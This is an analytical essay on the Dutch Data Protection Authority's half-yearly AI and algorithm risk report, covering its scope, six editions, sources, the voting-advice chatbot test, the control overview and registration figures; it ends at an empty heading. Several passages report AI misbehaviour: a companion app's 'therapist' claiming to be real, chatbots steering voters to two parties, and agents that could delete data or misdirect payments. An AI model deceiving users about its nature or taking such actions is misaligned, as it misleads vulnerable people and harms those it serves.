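# The Dutch AI and Algorithmic Risks Report (RAN): design and method

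## What the report is, who makes it and whom it is for

The Rapportage AI- en Algoritmerisico's Nederland (RAN) is a half-yearly public report on how algorithms and artificial intelligence affect people in the Netherlands, and on how well the country manages the risks. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the Dutch Data Protection Authority, has published it since July 2023. The department that writes it, the AP's Department for the Coordination of Algorithmic Oversight (Directie Coördinatie Algoritmes, DCA), started in January 2023. Editions survey the past half-year and examine a few themes in depth, such as AI in hiring. Recent editions also include a control overview, a table in which the AP rates the state of Dutch risk management.

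### Why a privacy regulator watches algorithms

The AP is an independent regulator whose main task is to safeguard the fundamental right to protection of personal data. *Een korte introductie van de AP* (2026), a leaflet the AP sent to the Dutch Senate in January 2026, opens with that right. The wider task came after the childcare benefits scandal. The Dutch tax administration had wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded their benefits back. One of its risk-scoring algorithms took into account whether applicants had Dutch nationality. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the AP fined the tax administration later that year.

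The next coalition promised an algorithm supervisor and gave the task to the AP instead of founding a new body. This made sense because the AP already enforced the law on automated processing of personal data and had investigated the scandal. In the first edition, *Rapportage algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2023), the AP cites the scandal as proof that even simple systems, in which algorithms play only a small part, can do great harm. At the end of June 2023, the education minister also stopped a fraud-detection algorithm at DUO, the agency that pays student grants, after journalists investigated possible discrimination. The AP concluded from this case that awareness of the risks was high, but that government bodies' own checks were not yet robust enough to rely on.

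The coordinating role differs from ordinary enforcement. *AI and algorithm risks on the rise amidst increased use*, the AP's English press release on the second edition, describes the AP as the national coordinating authority for "risk signalling, advice, and collaboration", none of which includes the power to punish. The DCA looks across all sectors for risks that a single regulator might miss, analyses them and proposes policy. Sector regulators keep the lead in their own fields, and in 2023 the DCA expected the greatest difficulty where no such regulator exists.

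The AP needs a legal basis and a particular offender to investigate or fine. For investigations into algorithmic systems, it named two laws in 2023: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and the Dutch Police Data Act. Two cases from 2026 show how a fine differs from a warning. In August the AP fined Uber €825 million for deactivating drivers' accounts through automated systems without sufficiently informing the drivers, as Monterie (2026) reported in *AP legt Uber recordboete van 825 miljoen op* for the Dutch IT news site Computable. In October it sampled debt collection agencies and found that they use AI to estimate the chance of recovering a debt and to search registers and the internet for information about debtors. *AP ziet mogelijke risico's bij inzet van AI door incassobureaus* (Nieuws.nl, 2026) reports that the AP warned the whole trade of wrong decisions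 and discrimination, and wanted an accountable human involved in every important decision.

The RAN serves mainly to warn, but it is not entirely separate from the AP's supervision. In the sixth edition, *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), the AP announces that it will assess whether online job platforms meet the transparency requirements of the EU's Digital Services Act. A theme in the report can therefore give a sector early notice of supervision.

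The AP does this work with a shrinking budget. It will have €56.8 million in 2027, €3.1 million less than in 2026, according to *Bezuiniging op AP verzwakt privacytoezicht* (Monterie, 2026). Researchers from Tilburg University and the consultancy Berenschot have evaluated the authority. Their final report (Zouridis, Leenes and colleagues, 2024) is dated 31 October 2024, when the DCA was less than two years old and had published three editions of the RAN. In a July 2025 reply in the records of the Dutch parliament (Staten-Generaal, 2025), the government first considers whether the evaluation meets the legal requirement to examine how efficiently and effectively an independent public body works. Because the evaluation covered the AP as a whole, it is a poor basis for judging the RAN in particular.

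### What falls inside the report

The Dutch Data Protection Authority (AP)'s *Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands* (2023), the English version of the first edition, covers any system that can affect individuals or groups, from a single static algorithm to machine learning and neural networks. The AP does not distinguish between "algorithm" and "AI" in its risk analysis. It watches over public values and fundamental rights, including non-discrimination, explainability, freedom of expression and equality of opportunity. The AP says it aims to give a compact picture of current risks, not to make predictions.

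Many algorithms serve primarily as a safety or control component in a product or process, such as a controller that keeps a machine within safe limits. These "often fall outside the scope" of the report because the AP expects them, in principle, not to affect public values or fundamental rights. This presumption has become harder to defend. The sixth edition has a chapter on systemic risks, meaning failures that spread through systems that depend on one another, and its examples include algorithmic trading and cyberattacks. Such failures can harm many people through software that never makes a decision about any of them. The sixth edition's explanatory page repeats the range from fixed decision rules to neural networks, but not the exclusion.

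The report's decision not to separate algorithms from AI has mattered more in practice since the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, because that law applies only to AI. The Act sets duties according to risk, banning some practices and imposing strict requirements on high-risk systems. It also requires that people be told when, for instance, they are talking to a chatbot or looking at a deepfake. A single technology can fall into more than one class. Open Universiteit's *Emotion Recognition Systems under the AI Act* explains that the Act forbids systems that infer emotions at work and in education, and treats emotion recognition elsewhere as high-risk. Systems for selecting job applicants are also high-risk.

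An organisation that misjudges whether its software counts as AI may overlook its duties under the AI Act. MLex's *Speed up AI Act implementation, Dutch data watchdog urges government* (2026) reports that the AP found, in the sixth edition, that organisations frequently label AI systems as mere algorithms. In the fifth edition, the AP pointed to ambiguities in the Act's definition of an AI system, especially for systems with several components, according to PPC Land's *Netherlands regulatory sandbox to launch by 2026 as EU clarifies AI rules*. A report on both AI and algorithms covers these systems however they are labelled.

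The AI Act will also change the AP's role. The AP now mainly signals AI risks, but the government plans to have it enforce much of the Act as well. *Verbinding in het toezicht via coordinatie, expertise en infrastructuur* (2026), a government paper for the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, describes how the AP would supervise the banned practices, the transparency duties and high-risk uses in fields such as education, recruitment, law enforcement and migration. Two financial regulators would cover banks and insurers, and the European Commission supervises general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT.

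That will take time. When the sixth edition appeared, the starting date of the rules for high-risk systems still depended on European negotiations. Monterie (2026) reported in *AP waarschuwt* that by August 2026 the AP was telling certain organisations to prepare for December 2027, when they must start testing high-risk systems before using them. The AP also never expected the Act to settle everything. In the first edition it objected that the producers of many high-risk applications assess their own systems, so nobody independent confirms beforehand that the systems respect fundamental rights.

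The algorithm register, a public website where Dutch government bodies describe the algorithms they use, is another instrument that recurs throughout the series. A municipality writes in the Gemeenteblad (2025), the official gazette for local government, that the register's purpose is to win trust through transparency. In July 2023 the AP welcomed the register and asked for a risk-based duty to fill it, with a deadline for high-risk algorithms, and it was still asking in February 2026. The AP writes in the sixth edition that registration remains almost entirely voluntary, so the public can consult only a selection. Some bodies have set their own targets. One ministry told the Tweede Kamer that it was working towards an updated register by March 2026, with every algorithm it then considered to have a significant impact.

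### Six editions and a changing title

The AP closes the sixth edition with a list of its predecessors, which supplies the themes below.

| Edition | Published | Title in English | Themes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAN 1 | July 2023 | Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands | Algorithms in law enforcement, payments and social benefits |
| RAN 2 | Around the turn of 2023 to 2024 | AI & Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands | Generative AI and foundation models; the workplace; education |
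| RAN 3 | July 2024 | AI & Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands | Information in a democracy; democratic control of AI; profiling, selection and the random sample |
| RAN 4 | 12 February 2025 | AI & Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands | Fundamental rights and public values; chatbot apps as friends and therapists; AI literacy |
| RAN 5 | 15 July 2025 | AI & Algorithms Netherlands | Emotion recognition; algorithm registration |
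| RAN 6 | February 2026 | AI & Algorithms Netherlands | Systemic risks; recruitment and selection |

The AP's list dates RAN 2 to December 2024, which cannot be right, because Computable's *AP waarschuwt voor incidenten met ai* (2024) covered RAN 3 on 19 July 2024. The AP had planned RAN 2 for the end of 2023, so the list probably has the wrong year. In the body of RAN 6, the AP similarly dates a warning about chatbots for friendship to 2024 but cites the February 2025 edition for it. These errors are small, and the AP warns that the report may contain some, but anyone using the list to reconstruct the series should check its dates.

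RAN 1 was a preliminary edition. The AP described it as a first picture and used it partly to develop the method. The AP announced that the first full edition would follow at the end of the year and draw on risk signals from other regulators.

A search found neither the full text of RAN 5 nor any RAN 7. The date given for RAN 5 comes from PPC Land and from *Netherlands*, by the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, and the title comes from an AP press text. On a half-yearly schedule, a seventh edition would have been due in the summer of 2026. The October warning about debt collectors might have come from that edition, but Nieuws.nl does not mention any edition.

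The title has changed twice. "Algorithmic risks" became "AI and algorithmic risks" with the second edition. That title was still in use for the third, *Rapportage AI- & Algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2024), and for the AP's short summary of the fourth. The AP dropped the word "risks" with RAN 5 in July 2025. Its press text, reproduced in Security Management's *AP waarschuwt voor inzetten AI bij herkennen van emoties*, uses the title "Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland".

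The AP gives no reason for the change, either in that press text or in the sixth edition's explanation of the series. The surrounding wording has also become friendlier to AI, though the subject is much the same. The subtitle changed from insight into the "risks and effects" of the use of algorithms in 2023 to insight into the "effects and risks" of their development and use in 2026. The AP first wrote that the RAN describes risks, and now writes that it describes trends and developments and gives a picture of opportunities and risks. But the AP had already urged readers in the first edition not to forget the positive effects, and at one point in the introduction had even called the series "Rapportage Algoritmes Nederland". In the sixth edition, it still describes the purpose as giving a comprehensible picture of current risks.

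### The English versions

The first three editions have been translated into English in full. Judging by the file's web address, the first translation probably came out around October 2023, three months after the Dutch original. The third, *AI & Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands* (2024), was in circulation by September 2024, about two months after the original, and its table of contents matches the Dutch chapter by chapter, including the appendix.

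They are not always exact. Three passages in the first edition differ in ways that matter:

- The Dutch text has it that the need to steer actively against discrimination, arbitrariness and deception has sunk in deeply. In the English there is "no widespread awareness" of that need, which is the opposite. Perhaps a "now" lost its last letter.
- In a Dutch heading, socially important organisations *sometimes* treat algorithms as an internal matter for which they owe little account. In the English heading they *often* do.
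- The AP warns in Dutch against new applications as long as nobody has inventoried the possible risks to fundamental rights. In English the warning holds until there is assurance that the application does not violate those rights, a much harder test to pass.

A reader who wants to quote the AP's position should go back to the Dutch.

Digital Policy Alert lists the sixth edition as published on 5 March 2026, but the Dutch cover is dated February. The later date could be that of a translation, though the tracker's entry doesn't indicate one. The tracker dated the fifth edition by its original Dutch release, so it is somewhat more likely that the AP published the Dutch version of the sixth on 5 March. According to MLex, the AP's press statement followed on 16 March, which doesn't establish when the report itself was published.

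### Readers

The AP described its intended audience most fully in the first edition, naming private and public organisations, politicians, policymakers and the public. It wanted to alert them in time for them to act. It offered the detailed analyses specifically to organisations and policymakers who want to reduce the chance of unwanted effects. It also appealed directly to the outgoing cabinet and both houses of parliament to speed up work on rules and supervision.

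The third edition addressed the widest audience. In it, the AP called for vigilance from everyone, "from Ministers to citizens and from CEOs to consumers". Much of the advice in the fifth was for companies that sell AI. According to PPC Land's summary, they should start preparing for the AI Act from the legal text and existing good practice, without waiting for official technical standards. In the sixth, the AP again names organisations and policymakers as the users of its analyses and recommendations, and adds that the report can help people understand and discuss algorithms. It asks the new cabinet to invest in the algorithm register and in the capacity of regulators, and asks providers of recruitment software to prepare for the requirements on high-risk systems. It mentions job applicants mainly as people who should know their rights better, but does not claim that they will read the report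 to learn them.

On 23 April 2025 the lower house's committee on digital affairs asked the cabinet to respond to RAN 4. The state secretary for the interior replied on 21 August in *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), six months after the AP published RAN 4 and five weeks after it published the next edition.

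## Where the information comes from

At the end of the sixth edition, the AP names three sources: its network of supervisors, desk research, and conversations with relevant Dutch and international organisations. It adds that its view is still incomplete in many areas and that "errors or omissions in this RAN are possible". The list omits findings from the AP's own supervision and tests, which are often the strongest evidence in the series.

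### Supervisors and conversations

The AP mentions the Samenwerkingsverband Digitaal Toezicht (a Dutch partnership of digital regulators) and the European Data Protection Supervisor's Digital Clearing House as examples of the network. Regulators exchange knowledge there, and the AP describes the RAN as an important basis for its contribution to joint analysis. Information therefore flows in both directions, and it is hard to tell from the report which information came from the network.

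The clearest evidence of other regulators' input is in published documents. The warning about the financial sector's reliance on the same few IT suppliers comes from a 2025 report by the Dutch central bank and the financial markets authority. The media regulator supplies the figure that 11% of people aged 18 to 34 use chatbots for news, against 5% of all Dutch people. The AP takes its model for managing systemic risks, which has three lines of defence, from a 2015 central bank paper. Anyone can download these documents, so using them could also count as desk research. Other regulators may also have suggested in confidence what the AP should look at, but readers cannot check that.

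The network seems to have contributed less at the start, since the AP left other regulators' risk signals for the second edition.

The conversations are even harder to trace, because the AP does not list the organisations it spoke to or say how many there were. Some of its key messages probably draw on these talks. For instance, it writes that organisations call poor data quality the greatest obstacle to reliable AI results, and that they are unsure how to classify their systems under the AI Act. Readers cannot tell how many organisations said this, or whether they were ministries or software firms.

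The AP had firmer support for some similar claims in the third edition. It cited an Ipsos poll of 23,685 people in 32 countries, in which 36% of Dutch respondents saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products. That was down from 43% a year earlier and was the lowest share of any country in the poll. In the sixth edition, the AP calls public trust "fragile" but gives no comparable figure.

### Desk research

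Most of the first chapter of the sixth edition is based on what others have published. The opening section, on generative AI, has 48 endnotes. Roughly 30 cite material from news media and broadcasters, including an episode of the American satirical programme *Last Week Tonight*. Most of the rest cite company announcements, surveys and academic papers.

Press reports are enough to establish that something happened, such as Spotify acting against a flood of AI music, but they are much weaker evidence of a trend. For example, the AP writes that incidents of psychosis linked to chatbots increased, citing one Dutch and one American news item, but we can't tell from these whether there were more cases or more coverage.

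The report also cites several studies second-hand. The AP repeats an MIT study's finding that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots fail, citing an article in *Fortune*. The AP also says research has shown that LinkedIn displays high-status and technical vacancies to men sooner than to women with similar profiles, citing an article on the website of 3Plus International, a careers network.

The AP misreports at least one example from its sources. It describes a recruiting tool that Amazon "used in 2018" and that had learned to prefer men. In the headline of the October 2018 article that the AP cites, Reuters reported that Amazon had scrapped the tool. The AP also uses the case to illustrate bias in AI-written job advertisements, although the AP itself says that Amazon had trained the tool on CVs and that it favoured male candidates. These mistakes don't affect the general point that a system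 can learn old prejudices from old data.

The chart of model performance has different weaknesses. In December 2025 the AP took scores from two public leaderboards. Llm-stats.com gave results on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and a leaderboard from the software company Vectara gave hallucination rates. The AP plotted an "old" and a "new" model each from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, without naming the versions, and concluded that new models show no consistent progress on hallucination. Three pairs of models on one leaderboard are weak evidence for that conclusion. Vectara's test also measures only how often a model adds unsupported details when it summarises a text, whereas the AP defines hallucination as giving unreliable answers with great confidence. Because leaderboards change, a reader cannot reconstruct the chart later from the links alone.

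The thematic chapters have better sources. The one on systemic risks draws on the OECD, the Netherlands Court of Audit and the Dutch government's scientific council. The one on recruitment uses several academic papers, though here too the AP sometimes claims more than they support. The AP warns that a candidate's match with a vacancy may depend on trivial details such as the file format of the CV. The audit it cites examined tools that predict personality, so it makes the same flaw in matching software plausible but does not demonstrate it.

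### What the AP and its guests add

As a supervisor, the AP can get information that desk research cannot provide. The Dutch tax administration uses more than a hundred algorithmic selection models, for instance to pick tax returns for closer checks. In 2025 the AP examined how the administration justified these models. A large share of the choices of selection criteria were based on general experience or had no written record. For some models nobody knew whether a human took part in the decision, and only a small share of the models had gone through a privacy assessment. The AP presents these findings as a lesson for every organisation that uses selection models. That is sensible advice, but first-hand evidence about one organisation does not show how common the faults are elsewhere.

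For the recruitment chapter, the AP also tried out an assessment tool as both employer and candidate. It invented a vacancy for a sales manager and three candidates, who each took four tests covering verbal, numerical and inductive reasoning and behaviour at work. Each candidate received a five-page report describing general character traits, with no judgement of their suitability for the job. The employer received a 26-page report on each candidate, with scores and outspoken judgements for each competence, and a ranking of all three. One candidate was described to themselves as "focused on relationships", while the employer saw a score of 2 out of 5 for showing understanding, labelled a "pitfall".

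Testing a single tool with three invented people is enough to show that such a gap exists, but not whether the tool predicts performance or discriminates. The AP concedes that a supervisor would need many similar and differing profiles to find that out, as well as deeper access than employers have. Even ordinary access is difficult to get, because suppliers mostly sell by contract and some sell only to larger organisations, for example those with more than 1,000 employees.

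Other bodies supply some of the information that the AP cannot. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which rules on individual discrimination complaints, wrote a full-page box for the same chapter. According to the institute, nearly all employers use algorithms in recruitment to some degree but hardly check them for fairness, mostly because they don't know how. The institute also describes its ruling against Meta, whose algorithm disproportionately showed vacancies for stereotypically male jobs to men and stereotypically female jobs to women. The institute found discrimination because Meta could not justify the difference.

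The box also includes a legal test that is missing from the AP's own material. The institute requires application procedures to be transparent, verifiable and systematic, and thinks that an AI system nobody can explain will very probably fail this test. The box ends with advice for employers, such as advertising vacancies through several channels and comparing which candidates each one brings in.

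The AP clearly marks the box as the institute's work, but the box and the AP's own text are not fully independent. Both warn that counting uninterrupted years of service can discriminate, and the AP's endnote for its passage on bias leads back to the institute. The example therefore counts as one piece of evidence, even though it appears in two chapters.

### Chatbots as voting advisers

The AP's test of chatbots' voting advice was much larger. On 21 October 2025, eight days before the Tweede Kamer election, the AP warned voters not to rely on chatbots for this advice. It published the evidence in a RAN special, a short publication between regular editions, and summarised it in the sixth edition.

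The AP started from two established Dutch voting aids, Kieskompas and StemWijzer, which are websites where voters respond to policy statements and see which parties come closest to their views. It used the statements to build voter profiles that matched the positions of particular parties. It then gave the profiles to four chatbots, which Euronews (2025) lists as ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat, and asked each for the top three parties for each profile. The AP compared this advice with the party each profile was based on. An accurate chatbot should have put that party first, or at least in the top three.

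Press accounts differ on the number of profiles. Euronews gives 200 for each party in parliament, while Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) gives 1,500 fictitious profiles. Fifteen parties had won seats at the previous election, so 200 each would make 3,000, twice Al Jazeera's figure. Perhaps the AP made 1,500 profiles for each voting aid, but that is a guess.

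In over 56% of cases, the top recommendation was either the PVV, Geert Wilders's far-right party, or GroenLinks-PvdA, the joint list of the greens and Labour. For one chatbot, the share was over 80%, according to the AP's press release *AP warns* (2025). D66, the SP, the VVD and the animal rights party came first much less often. Some parties, including the Christian democratic CDA and the farmers' party BBB, almost never came first, according to the Dutch release in Security Management.

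If each of fifteen parties had the same number of profiles and a chatbot matched every profile correctly, any two parties together would come first in about 13% of cases. The actual share was more than four times as high, and with so many profiles, sampling error can't plausibly explain the gap.

In the sixth edition, the AP describes a "vacuum cleaner effect": the chatbots mostly sent left-progressive profiles to GroenLinks-PvdA and right-conservative ones to the PVV, and hardly ever recommended parties in the centre. According to the less precise press release, the chatbots arrived at the same two parties whatever the user asked. But their advice did depend on the profile. They recognised the broad direction of someone's views but failed to tell neighbouring parties apart. The AP did not suspect intent. In The Jakarta Post's *Don't ask AI how to vote, says Dutch watchdog* (2025), it attributes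 the shortcomings to the way chatbots operate.

Each profile started from a party, whereas many real voters agree with one party on housing and another on migration. Real users also phrase questions in their own way, ask follow-up questions and may ignore the answer. The AP didn't measure any of this, nor whether anyone changed their vote. The 56% is therefore not an estimate of how many voters would receive that advice. If the profiles were spread evenly over parties, small parties counted as much as large ones, and in the actual electorate more people would have had good reason to get the PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA as their top recommendation.

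The number of people exposed is uncertain too. A survey in the University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) found that 17.2% of people aged 18 to 34 were likely to ask AI for voting advice and another 18.6% might. Among people aged 55 and older, 5.9% were likely to. These are stated intentions, but they suggest that a sizeable minority of young voters and a small minority of older ones would use AI this way.

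The AP's second reason for the warning is that voters, researchers and journalists cannot check how a chatbot reaches its result, though they can with an ordinary voting aid. This objection would still hold if a newer model matched profiles far better. The AP also extended the warning to the 2026 municipal elections. The evidence for that is weaker, because it had tested only national parties, but the extension seems reasonable, since chatbots probably have less information about local parties.

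The test had some effect. The cabinet told the Tweede Kamer that the report was one reason for its talks with chatbot companies about protecting elections and public debate.

### Municipalities and companion apps

For the third edition, the AP studied whether elected representatives can control the AI that governments use. It used a survey to study municipalities, which it chose because local and regional governments use the most AI systems in the public sector. Municipal organisations had only a limited overview of their own systems, and councillors doubted whether they knew enough about AI. Only a few local audit offices investigated such systems, and then only occasionally.

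The survey can support the first and third findings fairly directly. The second concerns confidence rather than knowledge, and a councillor who doubts herself may well ask better questions than one who doesn't. In a position paper in the Senate's records, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) turned the results into a list of conditions for democratic control, including enough staff, transparency, money for independent periodic checks, and access to outside expertise for representatives. The AP adds that many of its conclusions also hold for regional and national government. That is likely for transparency but less obvious for expertise, since a national parliament has far more support than a village council.

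For the fourth edition, the AP held conversations with apps that offer a virtual friend or therapist. Its short summary of the edition reproduces one from 21 October 2024, in which the app's "therapist" claims to be real. The AP judged that such apps lack nuance and are harmful. A transcript shows that an app can mislead a user in this way, which is serious when the user is in distress. It does not give a rate, as the voting test does, or show what happened to actual users.

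The AP later used outside surveys to show how widely AI chatbots are used. In the sixth edition it cites British research in which 64% of children, and 71% of vulnerable children, used them. Statistics Netherlands had reported 34% among Dutch 12- to 18-year-olds in 2024. Different ages, years and questions may explain much of the difference, so the British figures are a poor guide to Dutch children.

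### How the AP seems to choose its themes

The AP does not explain how it selects its themes in the sixth edition or in the key messages of the third. The list of editions suggests a few motives, one of which is the law. AI literacy became a duty on 2 February 2025 and was a theme that same month. The ban on recognising emotions at work took effect on the same day, and emotion recognition became a theme in July. Recruitment was a theme while suppliers were waiting for the high-risk rules and the AP was planning to supervise online job platforms.

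The report also draws on events and outside rankings. The voting test came just before an election. For systemic risks, the AP cites the World Economic Forum's risk ranking, in which the harmful effects of AI rise strongly over the coming years.

These reasons are sensible, but together they favour subjects that already have a law, a date or news coverage. In the third edition, the AP described the view of AI in health care, education, housing and public transport as murky. Education had already been a theme by then, but health care, housing and public transport have not become themes since.

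## How an edition tracks risks, incidents and policy

The themes fill just under half of RAN 6. The key messages, the control overview and a long chapter on developments and policy come before them. In these three parts, the AP follows the general situation from one half-year to the next.

### From key messages to themes

The AP opens RAN 6 with eleven key messages on three pages. The first four concern recruitment, the subject of the last chapter, and the tenth covers systemic risks. Most messages combine a finding with a demand or a plan. In the fourth, for instance, the AP writes that little public information exists about which organisations use which AI systems to recruit staff, and promises to work on this in 2026.

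Chapter 1 follows the two-page control overview and is the longest chapter, at 18 pages. It covers generative AI, AI agents (systems that can act on their own), the international AI race, the government's own algorithms, and children online. The AP usually describes a development, then its risks, then possible safeguards. For example, it notes that Microsoft is building an AI agent into Windows 11, warns that an agent could delete data or pay the wrong person, and advises organisations to limit each agent to one specific task.

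RAN 3 covered "policy and regulation" in a separate chapter 5, followed by an appendix on why AI risks are so complex to manage. In RAN 6, the AP merged policy into chapter 1 and dropped the appendix. Each rule now appears closer to the problem it is meant to solve, but a reader interested only in policy has to look in several places. The AI Act is in the section on the AI race, the algorithm register is in the section on government, and the advice to the cabinet is in a box after the pages on children.

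The AP begins the chapter on systemic risks by explaining how a manageable risk can grow. Many organisations may depend on one supplier, linked systems may fail together, or a model may train on AI output and accumulate small errors. The AP then gives six examples. In one, from 10 October 2025, trading algorithms reacted in the same way to a fall in cryptocurrency prices and set off a chain of sales, and about $7 billion disappeared in 40 minutes.

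The AP then compares such examples with the law. The AI Act identifies general-purpose models with systemic risk by their computing power, and the Digital Services Act requires assessments of systemic risk only from very large platforms. A simple trading algorithm falls under neither provision. EU financial law has its own rules on algorithmic trading, so the example isn't ideal, but the gap matters for sectors without such rules. The AP's three lines of defence are to remove threats, make systems more resilient, and limit the damage, for instance with circuit breakers that halt trading.

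The recruitment chapter follows an application from the job advertisement to the rejection. The AP argues that a small bias at each step can add up to a large one, so checking each system separately is not enough. It does not measure this accumulation, but its examples show how early the selection starts. One municipality uses a game to sort candidates into high, medium and low fit before the first interview. Applicants for a bus driver job had to play a game about spotting fish and birds before the employer would consider them.

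### The control overview

In the control overview, the AP rates how well the country manages algorithms and AI on nine pillars. It uses four colour-coded ratings: on course (green), needs attention (light pink), needs heightened attention (purple) and insufficient progress (dark purple). RAN 6 gives each pillar's current rating, the previous one and a short reason.

The earliest version of the overview found dates from February 2025, in the AP's summary of RAN 4, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *In het kort* (2025). It has the same nine pillars but gives no reasons. The overview may be older, because although RAN 3's contents page lists no such table, neither does RAN 6's.

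| Control pillar | RAN 4, February 2025 | RAN 5, summer 2025 | RAN 6, winter 2025/2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grip on the development and volatility of the technology | Heightened attention | Heightened attention | Heightened attention |
| Understanding and manageability of new risks | Heightened attention | Heightened attention | Heightened attention |
| National AI ecosystem | Attention | Attention | On course |
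| Trust, attention and knowledge in society | On course | On course | On course |
| Frameworks and powers for supervision | On course | Attention | Insufficient progress |
| Harmonised, usable standards | Insufficient progress | Heightened attention | Insufficient progress |
| Registration and transparency | Heightened attention | Insufficient progress | Insufficient progress |
| Sight of incidents and learning from them | Insufficient progress | Insufficient progress | Insufficient progress |
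| Governance, risk management and auditing | Heightened attention | Heightened attention | Heightened attention |

Within a year, the number of pillars with the worst rating rose from two to four. The rating for supervision fell furthest, from best to worst. The rating for the technical standards that should turn the AI Act into practical requirements rose one step in RAN 5 and fell back in RAN 6. The AP expected about ten standards, but only one was far enough along for consultation in autumn 2026.

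The national AI ecosystem was the only pillar to improve between RAN 5 and RAN 6. The AP cites new investment, new initiatives and the planned Dutch "AI factory", a national centre for AI computing and expertise. These are signs of growth rather than control. Elsewhere in RAN 6, the AP worries that the conditions for a healthy European AI ecosystem are not secure.

Nobody outside the AP could reproduce the ratings. The AP explains the colours, but RAN 6 and the summary of RAN 4 include no thresholds and no information on who decides the ratings. The scale also mixes how worrying a situation is ("needs heightened attention") with how slowly it is improving ("insufficient progress"), so a pillar in a bad state that is improving quickly has no obvious place on it.

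The standard also rises because, according to the AP, AI requires a higher level of control every year. A pillar may therefore stay purple despite improving, or turn dark purple without having changed. Raising the standard is sensible while the technology changes fast, but the AP doesn't indicate how much it has risen, so editions can only be compared roughly.

Some pillars cover too much for a single colour. The AP has rated the pillar for trust, attention and knowledge on course three times, even though it calls trust fragile in its reason for the latest rating. Elsewhere in RAN 6, it cites a finding by the EU's fundamental rights agency that many people in sectors with high-risk AI do not know how to assess or limit the risks. In a survey of Dutch residents that the AP published in April 2026, nearly two in five did not know of their right to human intervention when an automated system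 makes an important decision about them, according to PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights* (2026). Public attention may well be on course, but it is hard to argue the same for knowledge or trust.

The AP also has a stake in the rating for supervision. It expects to become the main supervisor under the AI Act, and in the same edition it asks for money to do the work. RAN 6 does not address this conflict. Much of the evidence for the rating is public. The Netherlands had missed the deadlines for setting up supervision, and the national implementing law was not in place. These facts justify a poor rating, but they don't determine whether it should be purple or dark purple.

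*Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens — Rapportage AI en Algoritmes Nederland (RAN)*, a guide from the Amsterdam research organisation Waag, describes an "AI-Impactbarometer" as part of the series. The term does not appear in the main text of RAN 6, and neither does OxRec, a tool for predicting reoffending that the guide lists among the cases. The barometer may be a loose name for the control overview, or part of another AP publication.

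### How registration got its rating

The AP gives more figures for registration than for any other pillar. The ministries identified 370 algorithms when they inventoried their systems for the AI Act. On 11 July 2025 the register contained only 199 from ministries and their agencies, and by 21 November it had 232. The AP credits the comparison to Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit. It dates the last figure to the end of 2025 in the text, but to 21 November in the chart.

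The register grew slightly in the second half of the year, from 54% to 63% of the inventory, although the AP sees no improvement and finds this worrying. At the current pace of seven or eight new entries a month, the register would reach 370 around the middle of 2027.

The percentages are rough because the two lists may not cover the same systems. The register also accepts algorithms that are not AI, so some of the 232 are probably missing from the inventory, and the real gap would then be larger. The ministries may have counted minor systems that hardly need an entry, which would make the gap less serious.

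The AP also looks at which algorithms organisations register. Between June and December 2025, almost 20% of new or updated entries were for secure email or anonymising documents. Only 15% were for core municipal tasks in social services and care, where an algorithm can affect someone's life far more. Many municipalities had registered nothing. On the positive side, the police had added CATCH, their facial recognition system, and CAS, which predicts where crime is likely. The Child Protection Board had added a system that predicts whether young sex offenders will reoffend.

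"Insufficient progress" is a fair verdict on registration, but the figures alone don't explain it, since the register has grown since February 2025, when the AP gave a milder rating. Registration is still almost entirely voluntary, although the government's plan to make it compulsory dates from 2022. The AP seems to have lowered its rating mainly because of this delay. It has good reason to care, as its position paper for the Senate called being able to see which algorithms are in use a fundamental condition for democratic control.

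### Incidents without a count

The incidents in RAN 6 come from the press, the courts and the AP's own supervision. The AP took the case of American parents who sued OpenAI after their teenage son's suicide from the press. The findings on selection models come from its supervision of the tax administration. The AP has since urgently asked the tax administration for an improvement plan and will monitor the work for several years.

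In the main court case, Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights organisation, sued Meta over how Facebook and Instagram choose what users see. Under the Digital Services Act, users of very large platforms must be able to choose a timeline that isn't based on profiling. Meta offered one, but the judge considered it too hard to find, and the apps kept switching back to the profiled version. The judge gave Meta two weeks to change this, with a penalty of up to €5 million, and Meta later won an extension until 31 December 2025. The AP explains that neither it nor the Dutch consumer authority could act, because that power lies with the Irish regulator and the European Commission. The report can therefore draw lessons from cases that the AP could not have handled as a supervisor.

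In RAN 6, the AP gives no total number of Dutch incidents, and in the summary of RAN 4 it admitted that there was still no adequate view of them. It writes in RAN 6 that incidents often stay hidden and that organisations learn too little from those that become known. It also expects the real number of mental health incidents involving chatbots to be higher than the visible number.

The edition comes closest to counting incidents in a box about the OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards, which tracks media reports. An incident has caused harm, while a hazard could cause it. The number of reports is rising, but their share of all news about AI has fallen slightly. Four themes take up a growing share of the coverage: synthetic media (such as deepfakes), children's safety, cyberattacks and fraud, and disruption of the labour market. The share for privacy, biometric data, health and self-driving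 vehicles is falling.

Media reports are useful for seeing what journalists notice, but they are a poor guide to what happens in the Netherlands. The AP warns that they do not perfectly represent actual incidents. It suggests that privacy may be declining as a topic partly because reporters now cover it within broader stories about AI, in which case the decline is weak evidence about the risk itself.

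A reporting duty can bring many incidents to a regulator's attention, as it does with data breaches. Organisations must report many of these breaches to the AP, which received more than 44,000 reports in 2025, over twice as many as the year before. The D66 politician El Boujdaini gave these figures in a committee debate in June 2026, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Bescherming persoonsgegevens en grote datalekken* (2026). Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents. The AP will still learn of only some incidents, because the duty will not cover every algorithm and some providers will fail to report. The rules for high-risk systems now start later, so any reliable count is probably further away too.

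### Advice and the government's answers

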